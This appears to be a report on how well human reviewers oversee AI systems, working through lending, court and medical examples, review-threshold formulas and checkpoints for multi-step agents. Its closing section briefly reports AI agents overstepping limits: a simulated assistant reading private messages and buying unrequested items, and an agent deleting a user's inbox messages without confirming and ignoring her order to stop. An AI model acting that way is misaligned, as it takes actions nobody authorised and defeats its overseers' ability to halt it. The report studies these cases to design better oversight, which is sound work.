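Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

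In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it.

The kind of task mattered too. When people chose between fixed options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). They did slightly better when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. AI may therefore help an underwriter more with drafting a credit memo than with deciding whether to approve a loan.

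Companies can also give people and AI different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work this way, too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons, although those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Automation bias, and an experiment on checking figures

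*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias, errors of omission and errors of commission. An underwriter makes an error of omission by not opening an applicant's payslip because the system raised no alert. They make an error of commission by seeing that the payslip contradicts the system's income figure and accepting the system's figure anyway. People also reject good advice from algorithms, particularly after they have seen one fail.

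*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 people on a task very similar to checking payslips. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

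Participants' success depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the rules, and 79% of participants rejected it.

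The applicant's misread income belongs to the easiest group. Even so, if the payslip reader gets 50 incomes wrong a month and reviewers catch 82%, nine will get through. Reviewers might catch fewer in practice, since they would see one error in every 200 payslips instead of four in every seven. They would probably do much worse if the payslip reader counted a one-off bonus as regular pay.

Missed errors are only half of the problem, because reviewers may also change correct figures. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

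e × c > (1 − e) × w

At the lender, the AI gets 0.5% of figures wrong (e) and the reviewer corrects 82% of those errors (c), so review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes less than about 0.41% of the correct figures (w). The table shows what happens to 10,000 payslips if w is 1%.

| Errors before review | Corrected | Missed | Newly introduced | Errors after review |
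|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| 1,000 | 820 | 180 | 90 | 270 |

The same reviewer removes most of the errors made by a poor payslip reader but doubles those made by a good one. This probably explains much of the performance loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was better than the person. The lender could avoid the loss by having a second employee check every change the reviewer makes. Checking about 140 changes a month would take less than five hours at two minutes each.

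Beck and colleagues also tested ways to improve the reviewers' work. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This group let more errors through than the others, apparently to save effort, but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues present the extra work mainly as a source of missed errors, but for a system that is nearly always right, the reduction in wrong rejections could matter more than the additional missed errors.

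A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because it was too small. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Scepticism helps when over half of the figures are wrong, but a lender that hired sceptics to check an AI reader with a 0.5% error rate might get worse results.

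Most of the participants had no stake in emissions data, so they may have been less careful than professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their work, and three other studies of such experts found only weak evidence of the bias. Underwriters may therefore be less prone to automation bias than these participants.

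### Default judgments: a case where help worked

In the United States, a court can issue a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people respond when a company sues them over a debt. Court staff have to check that the company's claim meets more than a dozen legal requirements, and they have an average of four minutes per case to do it.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether, 10% asked for too much money, and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

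They then built an assistant to help reviewers. GPT-4.1, a now old language model, reads the case files and picks out quotes and tables relevant to each requirement. Software searches for each quote in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends whether to mark the requirement as satisfied, and links its reasons to the remaining quotes.

In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the students, chosen at random, had the assistant. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. The table shows four of the seven requirements and the average of all seven.

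| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven | 88% | 93% | 94% |

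The assistant clearly helped in the first comparison. In the second, students with the assistant beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by about one point on average, which could be chance. This is still better than usual, because people using an AI that is more accurate than they are typically do worse than the AI alone.

The students accepted some of the assistant's wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. But they caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

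Worledge and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the task itself. The average case file has about 55 pages, so finding a payment date takes far longer than checking a highlighted one. The saving was largest for requirements that involved this kind of search. But the experiment doesn't show how much the citations contributed, because no group received recommendations without them.

The students were also new to the work and had more time than court staff. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court, which should show whether staff become less careful as they get used to the assistant.

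### Overrides at work

Experiments put reviewers in an artificial setting, but two studies of companies examined what happens when employees overrule a system as part of their job. The studies, both older than today's language models, found opposite effects.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and gave managers a recommendation based on the score. The more often managers went against the recommendations, the sooner their hires left. On average, the managers were wrong to overrule the test, though they may have thought they saw something it had missed.

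Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009). Staff could change the software's forecasts, and their changes improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help, probably because the employee knew something specific, such as that a big customer had just left. Small changes often made forecasts worse and may have been little more than tinkering. Staff also wrongly raised forecasts more often than they wrongly lowered them, which suggests optimism.

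The record in public agencies is mixed too. Green cites an evaluation of a tool that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. Staff overrode many of its errors. But judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London trusted live facial recognition too much, believing its matches were right three times as often as they were.

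The lender could check its overrides by recording the reason for each one and tracking how the loans perform. Refused applicants have no loans to track, so an underwriter's decision to refuse someone with a passing score needs more scrutiny before it takes effect.

### When the system is far better than the reviewer

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares an AI system, MAI-DxO, with a group of generalist physicians on simulated cases that both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials did so 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

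The study compared the two separately, but it is possible to estimate what a physician could add as a reviewer of the hard cases. If the system and the physician made their mistakes independently, 100 cases would divide up like this:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 30 | 53 |
| System wrong | 6 | 11 |

A physician who always knew when to overrule the system would raise its accuracy from 83% to 89%, but one who always trusted their own diagnosis would lower it to 36%. Even a physician who made all six possible good overrides would lower the system's accuracy if they also made more than six of the 53 possible bad ones.

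These numbers are rough. If physicians and the system tend to fail on the same cases, a reviewer can add even less. But recognising that a proposed diagnosis is wrong may be easier than finding the right one, in which case physicians would be better reviewers than their own scores suggest. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is preparing a study at a Boston hospital to see how the system performs alongside clinicians, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

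A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI system can still be valuable if they check something other than the system's judgement. A nurse who could never diagnose a rare disease can notice that the blood test belongs to another patient. An underwriter who predicts defaults less well than a scoring model shouldn't try to improve on the score, but they can easily check the recorded income against the applicant's payslip. The lender would learn more by asking underwriters whether the inputs are correct than whether they agree with the result.

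### Can a rule requiring review make things worse?

Green argues that human review can improve AI decisions. He examined 41 laws, bills and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and some require oversight to be "meaningful".

Green argues that banning solely automated decisions, giving officials discretion and requiring meaningful oversight all fail to protect people reliably. An agency can get around a ban by having someone approve each result. Discretion doesn't help if people tend to use it badly. Meaningful oversight usually requires officials to understand the system and weigh all the relevant information, but the evidence suggests they struggle to do either.

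Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight is worse than none, because it makes a faulty system seem acceptable. An agency that doubts its algorithm's accuracy can go ahead anyway by promising that an official will check each case. When something goes wrong, the official gets the blame instead of the managers who bought the system. Green thinks an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or withdrawn.

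One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent. If the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the judge's independence is not much of a safeguard.

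Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify its use of the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the justification for public review and approval. A private lender has no equivalent public process, but its validators could demand the same evidence before launch.

He argues convincingly against relying on reviewers to correct a bad model. If the lender's score treats self-employed applicants unfairly, adding an underwriter is a poor substitute for fixing the score. But he judges oversight mostly by whether it improves decisions on average, and there are other reasons to involve a person.

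A human reviewer can hear an applicant's challenge to a decision. The 50 applicants with misread incomes make up only 0.5% of the total, so correcting every one of these errors would hardly change the lender's accuracy, but each applicant still has a strong claim to have someone look at the payslip and reverse the refusal. Green objects that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom won't know how to use it. This is a good reason to prevent errors too, but not to abolish appeals.

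Review can also make someone responsible for the outcome. Gaube and colleagues warn that a company creates only an illusion of control if it gives overseers responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. An underwriter who has two minutes per file and can't see the payslip shouldn't be held responsible for errors made by the AI that reads it. The manager who deployed the AI is a better person to hold responsible, because they can change it.

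Human reviewers can improve decisions on unusual cases even when they are less accurate than the system overall. Suppose the system is right on 95% of ordinary files but only 50% of files from seasonal workers, who make up 2% of applicants. Its overall accuracy is 94%. An underwriter who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of file would raise accuracy for seasonal workers from 50% to 80%. Deciding which files to send to a person therefore matters as much as deciding whether to have reviewers.

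The lender would need to test this with its own staff, because people are not always better at unfamiliar cases. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three difficult tasks in which the examples differed from the AI's training data. People working with the AI still did no better than the AI alone.

### What helps reviewers do better

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer can reduce automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants using these designs relied less on wrong suggestions than those who saw the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so companies might struggle to keep staff using them.

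This approach suits payslips well. An employee could type in the income without seeing the extracted figure, and software could compare the two. If the employee gets 1% wrong and the payslip reader 0.5%, their figures will differ on about 150 of the 10,000 payslips each month, and someone can check those again. Both would be wrong on the same payslip only about once every two months if their mistakes are unrelated. The true number would be higher, because a blurred photograph could cause both to make a mistake. Typing in all 10,000 incomes at two minutes each would take 333 hours a month, which is a strong reason to do it only for some files.

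Having underwriters write down their own opinion before they see the model's prediction is less suitable for the credit decision itself. If the model predicts defaults much better than the underwriter does, this might only make the underwriter more reluctant to change their mind.

Training seems to help less than expected. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. The results from Beck and colleagues suggest that reviewers need subject knowledge more than warnings about AI, since they did worst on errors that required knowledge of the rules. Participants had completed a short tutorial and could see the rules on every screen, but this wasn't enough. In the default-judgment study, both groups had 80 minutes of training, so its effect can't be measured.

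The time reviewers spend on each case matters, though its effect is hard to separate from other factors. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the Los Angeles court rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Law students without the assistant, who had up to ten minutes a case instead of about four, rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. But they also had a checklist, which isn't part of the court's standard procedure. They also wrongly rejected many valid cases. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer were more accurate after the researchers adjusted for other differences, but the unadjusted correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero.

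None of these studies measured the effect of giving reviewers more authority. Reviewers need some authority, because a reviewer who can't change a decision has a correction rate of zero in the formula above. But the judges who detained defendants against the algorithm's recommendation had plenty of authority and often used it badly.

People also differ in how well they work with AI, and *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that comparing average scores can't explain why the combination succeeds or fails. The lender can at least measure its own reviewers by planting known errors in their files, though a small test gives only a rough estimate. If an underwriter finds eight out of ten planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

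The lender also has to include enough correct files to measure how often the underwriter changes a right answer. Checking payslips does more good than harm only if this happens less than 0.41% of the time. To be 95% confident that it does, the lender would need the underwriter to review about 730 correct payslips without wrongly changing any. That would take 24 hours, slightly longer than the original test of the payslip reader.

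## Which decisions should a person review?

An underwriter may be well worth paying for on files where the system often fails, even if the same underwriter makes decisions worse where the system is nearly perfect. The lender therefore has to choose which files to send to a person. A short calculation gives a starting point, but only if the system can identify which of its decisions are doubtful.

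### The break-even point

The calculation needs five numbers:

- p is the chance that the AI is wrong in a particular case.
- c is the share of errors that a reviewer catches and corrects.
- f is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly reverses.
- L is the loss from an error.
- r is the cost of a review.

Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the lender pays r, still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, and adds the ones that the reviewer introduces. Review pays if:

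pL > r + p(1 − c)L + (1 − p)fL

Dividing by L and collecting the terms with p gives:

p > (r/L + f) ÷ (c + f)

Suppose 4% of the lender's 10,000 monthly decisions are wrong. An error costs $500, and a review takes 20 minutes and costs $15. Reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly reverse 2% of correct decisions. With these invented figures, the threshold is (0.03 + 0.02) ÷ 0.62, or about 8.1%. The average decision has a 4% chance of error, which is well below the threshold.

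| What people review | Errors left | Cost of review | Loss from errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Every decision | 352 | $150,000 | $176,000 | $326,000 |
| The 1,000 least certain decisions | 296 | $15,000 | $148,000 | $163,000 |

The last row assumes that the 1,000 least certain decisions contain half of the errors, so the AI is wrong in 20% of them. It is wrong in only 2.2% of the other 9,000. If underwriters reviewed those as well, they would correct 120 errors and introduce 176.

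The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time and compares reviewing the 1,000 decisions with reviewing nothing.

| Change | Threshold | Monthly saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | $37,000 |
| Reviewers catch 30% of errors | 15.6% | $7,000 |
| Reviewers wrongly reverse 10% of correct decisions | 18.6% | $5,000 |
| An error costs $100 | 27.4% | −$4,600 |
| A review costs $60 | 22.6% | −$8,000 |
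| The 1,000 decisions contain only 40 errors | 8.1% | −$12,600 |

In the last case, the lender chooses files no better than at random, and it loses money even though its reviewers are as good as before.

The lender can estimate c and f from its own records. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) suggests sorting reviews into four outcomes: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an ambiguous case on. Someone has to establish the right answer afterwards, or the lender can't tell a good correction from a needless one.

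Some work is cheaper to do without AI. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier et al., 2026) calculates the cost of a correct answer at BMW, including the time staff spend checking the AI's answers, rerunning it after failures and sometimes doing the work themselves. On technical questions about vehicle faults, a model without adaptation cost $1.43 per correct answer, compared with $1 for doing the work by hand. The labour costs were assumptions and the models are now old, but a lender using AI to read handwritten payslips could easily get a similar result.

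### Errors that cost different amounts

The formula uses one loss for every error, but approving a bad loan usually costs a lender more than refusing a good one. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows how much unequal losses can change the threshold for review. Its system uses weather and river data to judge whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon on a given day. The paper assumes that the loss from missing a warm day is 100 times the loss from an expert review, and that the loss from a false alarm is three times as large as a review's. If the expert is always right, a "safe" result needs review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "too warm" result needs review when that chance exceeds 33%.

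Suppose the lender loses $5,000 on a wrong approval and $500 in profit on a wrong refusal. Its reviewers' mistakes have unequal costs too, since an underwriter who wrongly reverses a refusal creates a bad loan. With the same catch and reversal rates as before, the thresholds are:

- approvals: (15 + 0.02 × 500) ÷ (0.6 × 5,000 + 0.02 × 500) = 0.8%
- refusals: (15 + 0.02 × 5,000) ÷ (0.6 × 500 + 0.02 × 5,000) = 29%

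A lender that considered only its own losses would review many approvals and leave nearly all refusals to the system. An applicant refused because of a misread payslip would probably never get a review. L should therefore include the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant, although someone has to estimate that harm as a number.

### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose underwriters have 200 hours a month for reviews, enough for 600 files at 20 minutes each. Yu and colleagues prove that a company with a fixed number of reviews should use them on the cases with the largest expected savings. If some files take longer than others, the lender should rank them by savings per hour. Checking a file with a 30% chance of error takes an hour and avoids $83 of expected losses. Checking one with a 15% chance of error takes ten minutes and avoids $36.50, or $219 an hour, so the underwriters should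 review it first.

Reviews also delay other work, and *Queue & AI* (2026) includes that delay in the cost of a review. If checking one file costs the lender $10 through delays to others, r rises to $25 and the threshold rises from 8.1% to 11.3%. The lender would then review fewer files in busy weeks. This is efficient, but it makes an applicant's chance of a review depend partly on when they apply.

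Tired reviewers may catch fewer errors. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models people whose accuracy changes as their workload grows, and sets a minimum and a maximum workload. If the lender's underwriters caught only 40% of errors by late afternoon, the threshold would rise to 11.9%. The lender might do better to move the doubtful files to the morning.

### Does the system know when it is unsure?

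The lender can't observe p directly, so it must use an estimate, often the system's own confidence score. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 950 of every 1,000 decisions it makes with 95% confidence should be correct.

Poor calibration can send too many or too few decisions to review. Suppose the system gives 1,000 decisions a 5% chance of error when the true figure is 15%. None reaches the 8.1% threshold for review, although reviewing them all would save $21,500. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) therefore advises companies to check calibration before they choose a threshold. The check requires cases with known answers. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) suggests using pilot data with both the AI's output and a label a person has verified. Developers can then fit a curve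 that converts the raw scores into realistic probabilities.

Calibration matters less if the lender always reviews a fixed number of files, because the lender then only needs the most doubtful files ranked first. But a better ranking does not always lower the total cost of decisions. Yu and colleagues built a model that combined six kinds of warning sign to predict when the river system would be wrong. It ranked errors slightly better than the system's own confidence did (AUC 0.889 against 0.869), but it sent 44% of days to an expert instead of 31%, and the total daily cost was equivalent to 0.567 reviews instead of 0.416. Moving the automatic cut-off without using an expert cost 0.596. A lender should test that option too before it hires reviewers.

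Confidence is also less reliable on unfamiliar cases. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to ten other river stations, a check for unfamiliar data flagged every case. Sending every case to an expert was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the expert was always right and had unlimited time. The lender could face the same problem if it started accepting payslips from another country.

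**Learning to defer** is a more ambitious approach. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes it as the study of systems that either make a prediction or hand the decision to a human expert. Some methods also use experts' past decisions to learn where people do better than the model. This is useful because a reviewer can't always resolve a doubtful case. If a payslip photograph is too blurred for anyone to read, the lender should ask the applicant for a new one instead of sending the file to an underwriter.

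### How set-up changes what reviewers see

In *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, Yorke (2026) tested how much a review rule depends on how a company sets up its model. GPT-4o, now an old model, sorted 1,200 questions that MPs had asked the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight set-ups that differed in, among other things, whether the prompt included worked examples or asked the model to reason first. All eight agreed with human coders on 68% to 70% of questions.

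Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to each set-up, under which any answer with a score below 0.99 would go to a person. The share of answers sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. For the lender, that would mean reviewing between 90 and 4,100 files a month, which would take between 30 and almost 1,370 hours.

With the standard prompt, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers. Accuracy was 83.6% among the rest and 69.6% overall, so the flagged answers contained about 65% of the errors. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, overall accuracy was almost the same, but the rule flagged only 0.9% of answers and under 2% of the errors. A manager who looked only at accuracy would have missed this difference.

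Part of the difference may come from how Yorke extracted the scores. The procedure took the highest probability of any valid topic code at one point in the text, and when the model reasoned first, that point could come before its final answer. The study therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident, and it didn't test what reviewers would have done. But it does show that a small change to a prompt can nearly empty the review queue without anyone noticing. The lender should rerun its calibration check after every prompt change and track how many files reach its underwriters.

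Another common way to find doubtful answers is to ask the same question several times and flag any disagreement. In Yorke's experiment, the eight set-ups gave differing answers on 24.3% of questions, which included almost half of the standard set-up's errors. But on 191 questions, all eight gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. Some of those may be the coders' mistakes or questions with two reasonable answers. Even so, agreement between runs of the same model is weak evidence that the answer is right.

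### Guessing instead of abstaining

A language model can also abstain by saying that it does not know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this on factual questions. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 50% gives a wrong answer to half of the questions that it fails to answer correctly.

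Rates vary widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The rate can mislead on its own because a model that refused every question would score zero. The table combines the rate with the firm's other published scores to estimate what happens to 100 questions. The columns may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

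| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Fable answers the most questions correctly, but Argon gives the fewest wrong answers. If a person can settle each question in the last column correctly for $15, Argon would be the cheapest of the four when a wrong answer costs more than about $65, and Fable would be the cheapest when it costs less than $60. At the lender's $500 per error, Argon would be the best choice, even though it answers the fewest questions correctly.

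Models answer these general-knowledge questions from memory, so the figures don't show how often a model would guess at a smudged income on a payslip. The lender can measure this by including unreadable payslips in its tests and counting how many the reader declines. If a reader gives no confidence score, Lonkar advises recording the score as unavailable, since a missing score doesn't mean zero confidence. The lender then needs a separate rule for those files.

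### What the formula misses

**Rare, severe harm.** Suppose an error would send $1 million to the wrong account, while wrongly holding the payment would cost only $500. With the usual reviewer, a check is worth its cost if the chance of error is above roughly one in 24,000. Nobody can estimate such a small chance from an ordinary test. Lonkar notes that even when a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the risk stays above zero. The lender would need about 72,000 cases without an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 24,000. A more sensible rule is to require a person's approval for every payment above a fixed amount, whatever the system's confidence.

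A system can be calibrated overall but not for every group of applicants. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 decisions a 5% chance of error, and 50 are wrong, as predicted. If 36 of those errors are among 910 salaried applicants and 14 are among 90 self-employed applicants, the error rates are about 4% for the salaried and 16% for the self-employed. The self-employed rate is well above the review threshold, but none of these applicants gets a review because the system's 5% estimate is below it. The lender should check calibration separately for each large enough group. Sending more self-employed applicants to an underwriter would correct some of these errors but also make them wait longer.

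Where the law lets an applicant demand a human decision or reconsideration, the lender can't refuse on the grounds that the system was 99% confident. The lender has to set aside hours for these reviews before the ones that the formula selects. They may also be worthwhile, because applicants can often spot errors that the system made with high confidence.

**Confident errors.** In the lender's example, 200 of the 400 errors are among the 9,000 decisions that nobody reviews. A better threshold can't catch errors made with high confidence, so the lender needs checks that don't depend on confidence. Besides comparing the extracted and declared incomes, software can test whether gross pay minus deductions equals net pay. Lonkar recommends recording the results of such checks separately, because misread figures can add up by coincidence.

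### Random samples

Automatic checks find only the kinds of error someone has thought of. To find others, the lender has to have a person read a random sample of the unreviewed files. Otherwise the lender learns the true answer mostly for cases the system had marked as uncertain, and it could keep trusting a confidence score that no longer works.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food-aid payments, shows the value of reviewing more than the cases an AI flags. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by combining those reviews with ordinary ones. When the AI flagged all detectable errors, the figures were 21 and 27. The ordinary reviews were not necessarily random samples, and the results depend on the assumed detection rates.

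If the lender samples 300 of its 9,000 unreviewed decisions, it should expect about seven errors. Finding seven would put the true error rate between roughly 1% and 5%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious decline but not a small one. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would probably notice only four of the seven, so the lender would underestimate the rate. Two such reviewers working independently would catch 84%, if they didn't tend to miss the same errors.

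Small groups need extra samples. If seasonal workers make up 2% of applicants, a sample of 300 would include about six of them, too few to show whether the system treats them badly. The lender could add 100 of their files to the sample, as long as it gives those files less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

The lender could spread the main sample over three months. Its underwriters can do 600 reviews each month. It might reserve 50 for applicants who demand a review and 100 for the random sample, leaving 450 for the most doubtful files. The random sample would then displace 100 doubtful files a month. If each of those had a 12% chance of error, leaving them unreviewed would cost the lender about $2,700 a month in avoidable losses.

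## Can people oversee AI agents that take many steps on their own?

The lender can send a doubtful loan decision to an underwriter because each decision is separate and can wait until someone reads the file. An agent's work is harder to divide up because each step depends on earlier ones. Some steps also can't be undone, and the agent may finish before anyone has read what it did. People can still oversee an agent if they concentrate on a few important points in the task, but studies suggest they miss many errors even then.

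### Sixty steps in half an hour

Suppose the lender asks an agent to replace 40 office laptops for no more than $50,000. The agent searches suppliers' websites, compares quotes and places an order, taking 60 steps in 30 minutes. A buyer on the lender's purchasing team would need two hours to do the job by hand.

If each step produces 500 words of web pages, quotes and log entries, the buyer would have to read 30,000 words. At 240 words a minute, that would take just over two hours, four times as long as the agent took and slightly longer than doing the job without the agent.

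Errors can also build up. If each step had a 99% chance of being right and the agent never corrected itself, it would complete all 60 steps without a mistake only 55% of the time. A wrong warranty price at step 12 could lead the agent to choose the wrong supplier at step 30, and every later step would still look sensible.

Four of the 60 steps are hard to reverse. The agent sends the supplier a list of employees' home addresses for delivery, signs an order for $46,000, pays a $10,000 deposit and cancels the lease on the old laptops. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined almost a million actions by Anthropic customers' agents and classed 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, a 60-step agent would take about one irreversible action every two runs. But nearly half of the actions examined were in software engineering, where people can undo most changes. A purchasing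 agent takes a higher share of irreversible actions because its job is to commit money.

The law gives the lender little help in deciding when a person should step in. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act's oversight rules suit agents poorly because agents are meant to work largely without people. The strictest rules probably don't apply to this agent anyway, since buying laptops isn't a high-risk use under the Act.

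### Where to put the checkpoint

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses "checkpoint" to mean a point where the run pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. The table compares four choices, assuming the buyer takes ten minutes on average to notice and answer a request.

| What the buyer approves | Pauses | Added delay | What the buyer can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
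| The plan | 1 | 10 minutes | Mistakes in carrying it out, such as a wrong warranty price |
| Every action | 60 | 10 hours | Problems that no single action reveals, and anything approved out of habit |
| Commitments above $5,000 | 2 | 20 minutes | The address list, the cancelled lease and any number of smaller purchases |
| The final result | 1 | None before the order, 10 minutes after it | The chance to prevent a mistake that can't be undone |

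**Approving the plan** works best when little can change afterwards. If the chosen laptop is out of stock, the agent may substitute a model the buyer has never seen. The lender can reduce this risk by requiring a new approval whenever the agent departs from the plan.

**Approving every action** would be much quicker if the buyer stayed at the screen. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved each action blocked 60% of these seven on average and took 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds per action. At that speed, the buyer could approve all 60 steps in eight minutes, but eight seconds is too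 short to check a supplier's contract.

**A spending limit** is easy to enforce, but an agent can easily get around it by accident. If a supplier's website accepts only four laptops per order, the agent might place ten orders of $4,600 each, none of which needs approval. So the lender should also limit total spending on the task.

An approval limit also misses a series of small bad decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop and lost money over a month, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. An improved version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A manager who had to approve only sales above $5,000 would have seen none of this until someone added up the accounts.

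**Checking the final result** is enough for work that the company can discard, such as a draft report. For the laptops, this check would come after the supplier had received the deposit and the home addresses.

The lender can combine these checkpoints. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests classifying actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Software then blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the harmless ones and sends the rest to a person. The buyer could approve the plan first, then the order, deposit and address list together. Cancelling the lease should wait until the new laptops arrive, so it needs a third approval. The three approvals would add 30 minutes, compared with ten hours for approving every action.

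The purchasing system has to enforce these pauses, because an instruction to the agent may not be enough. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

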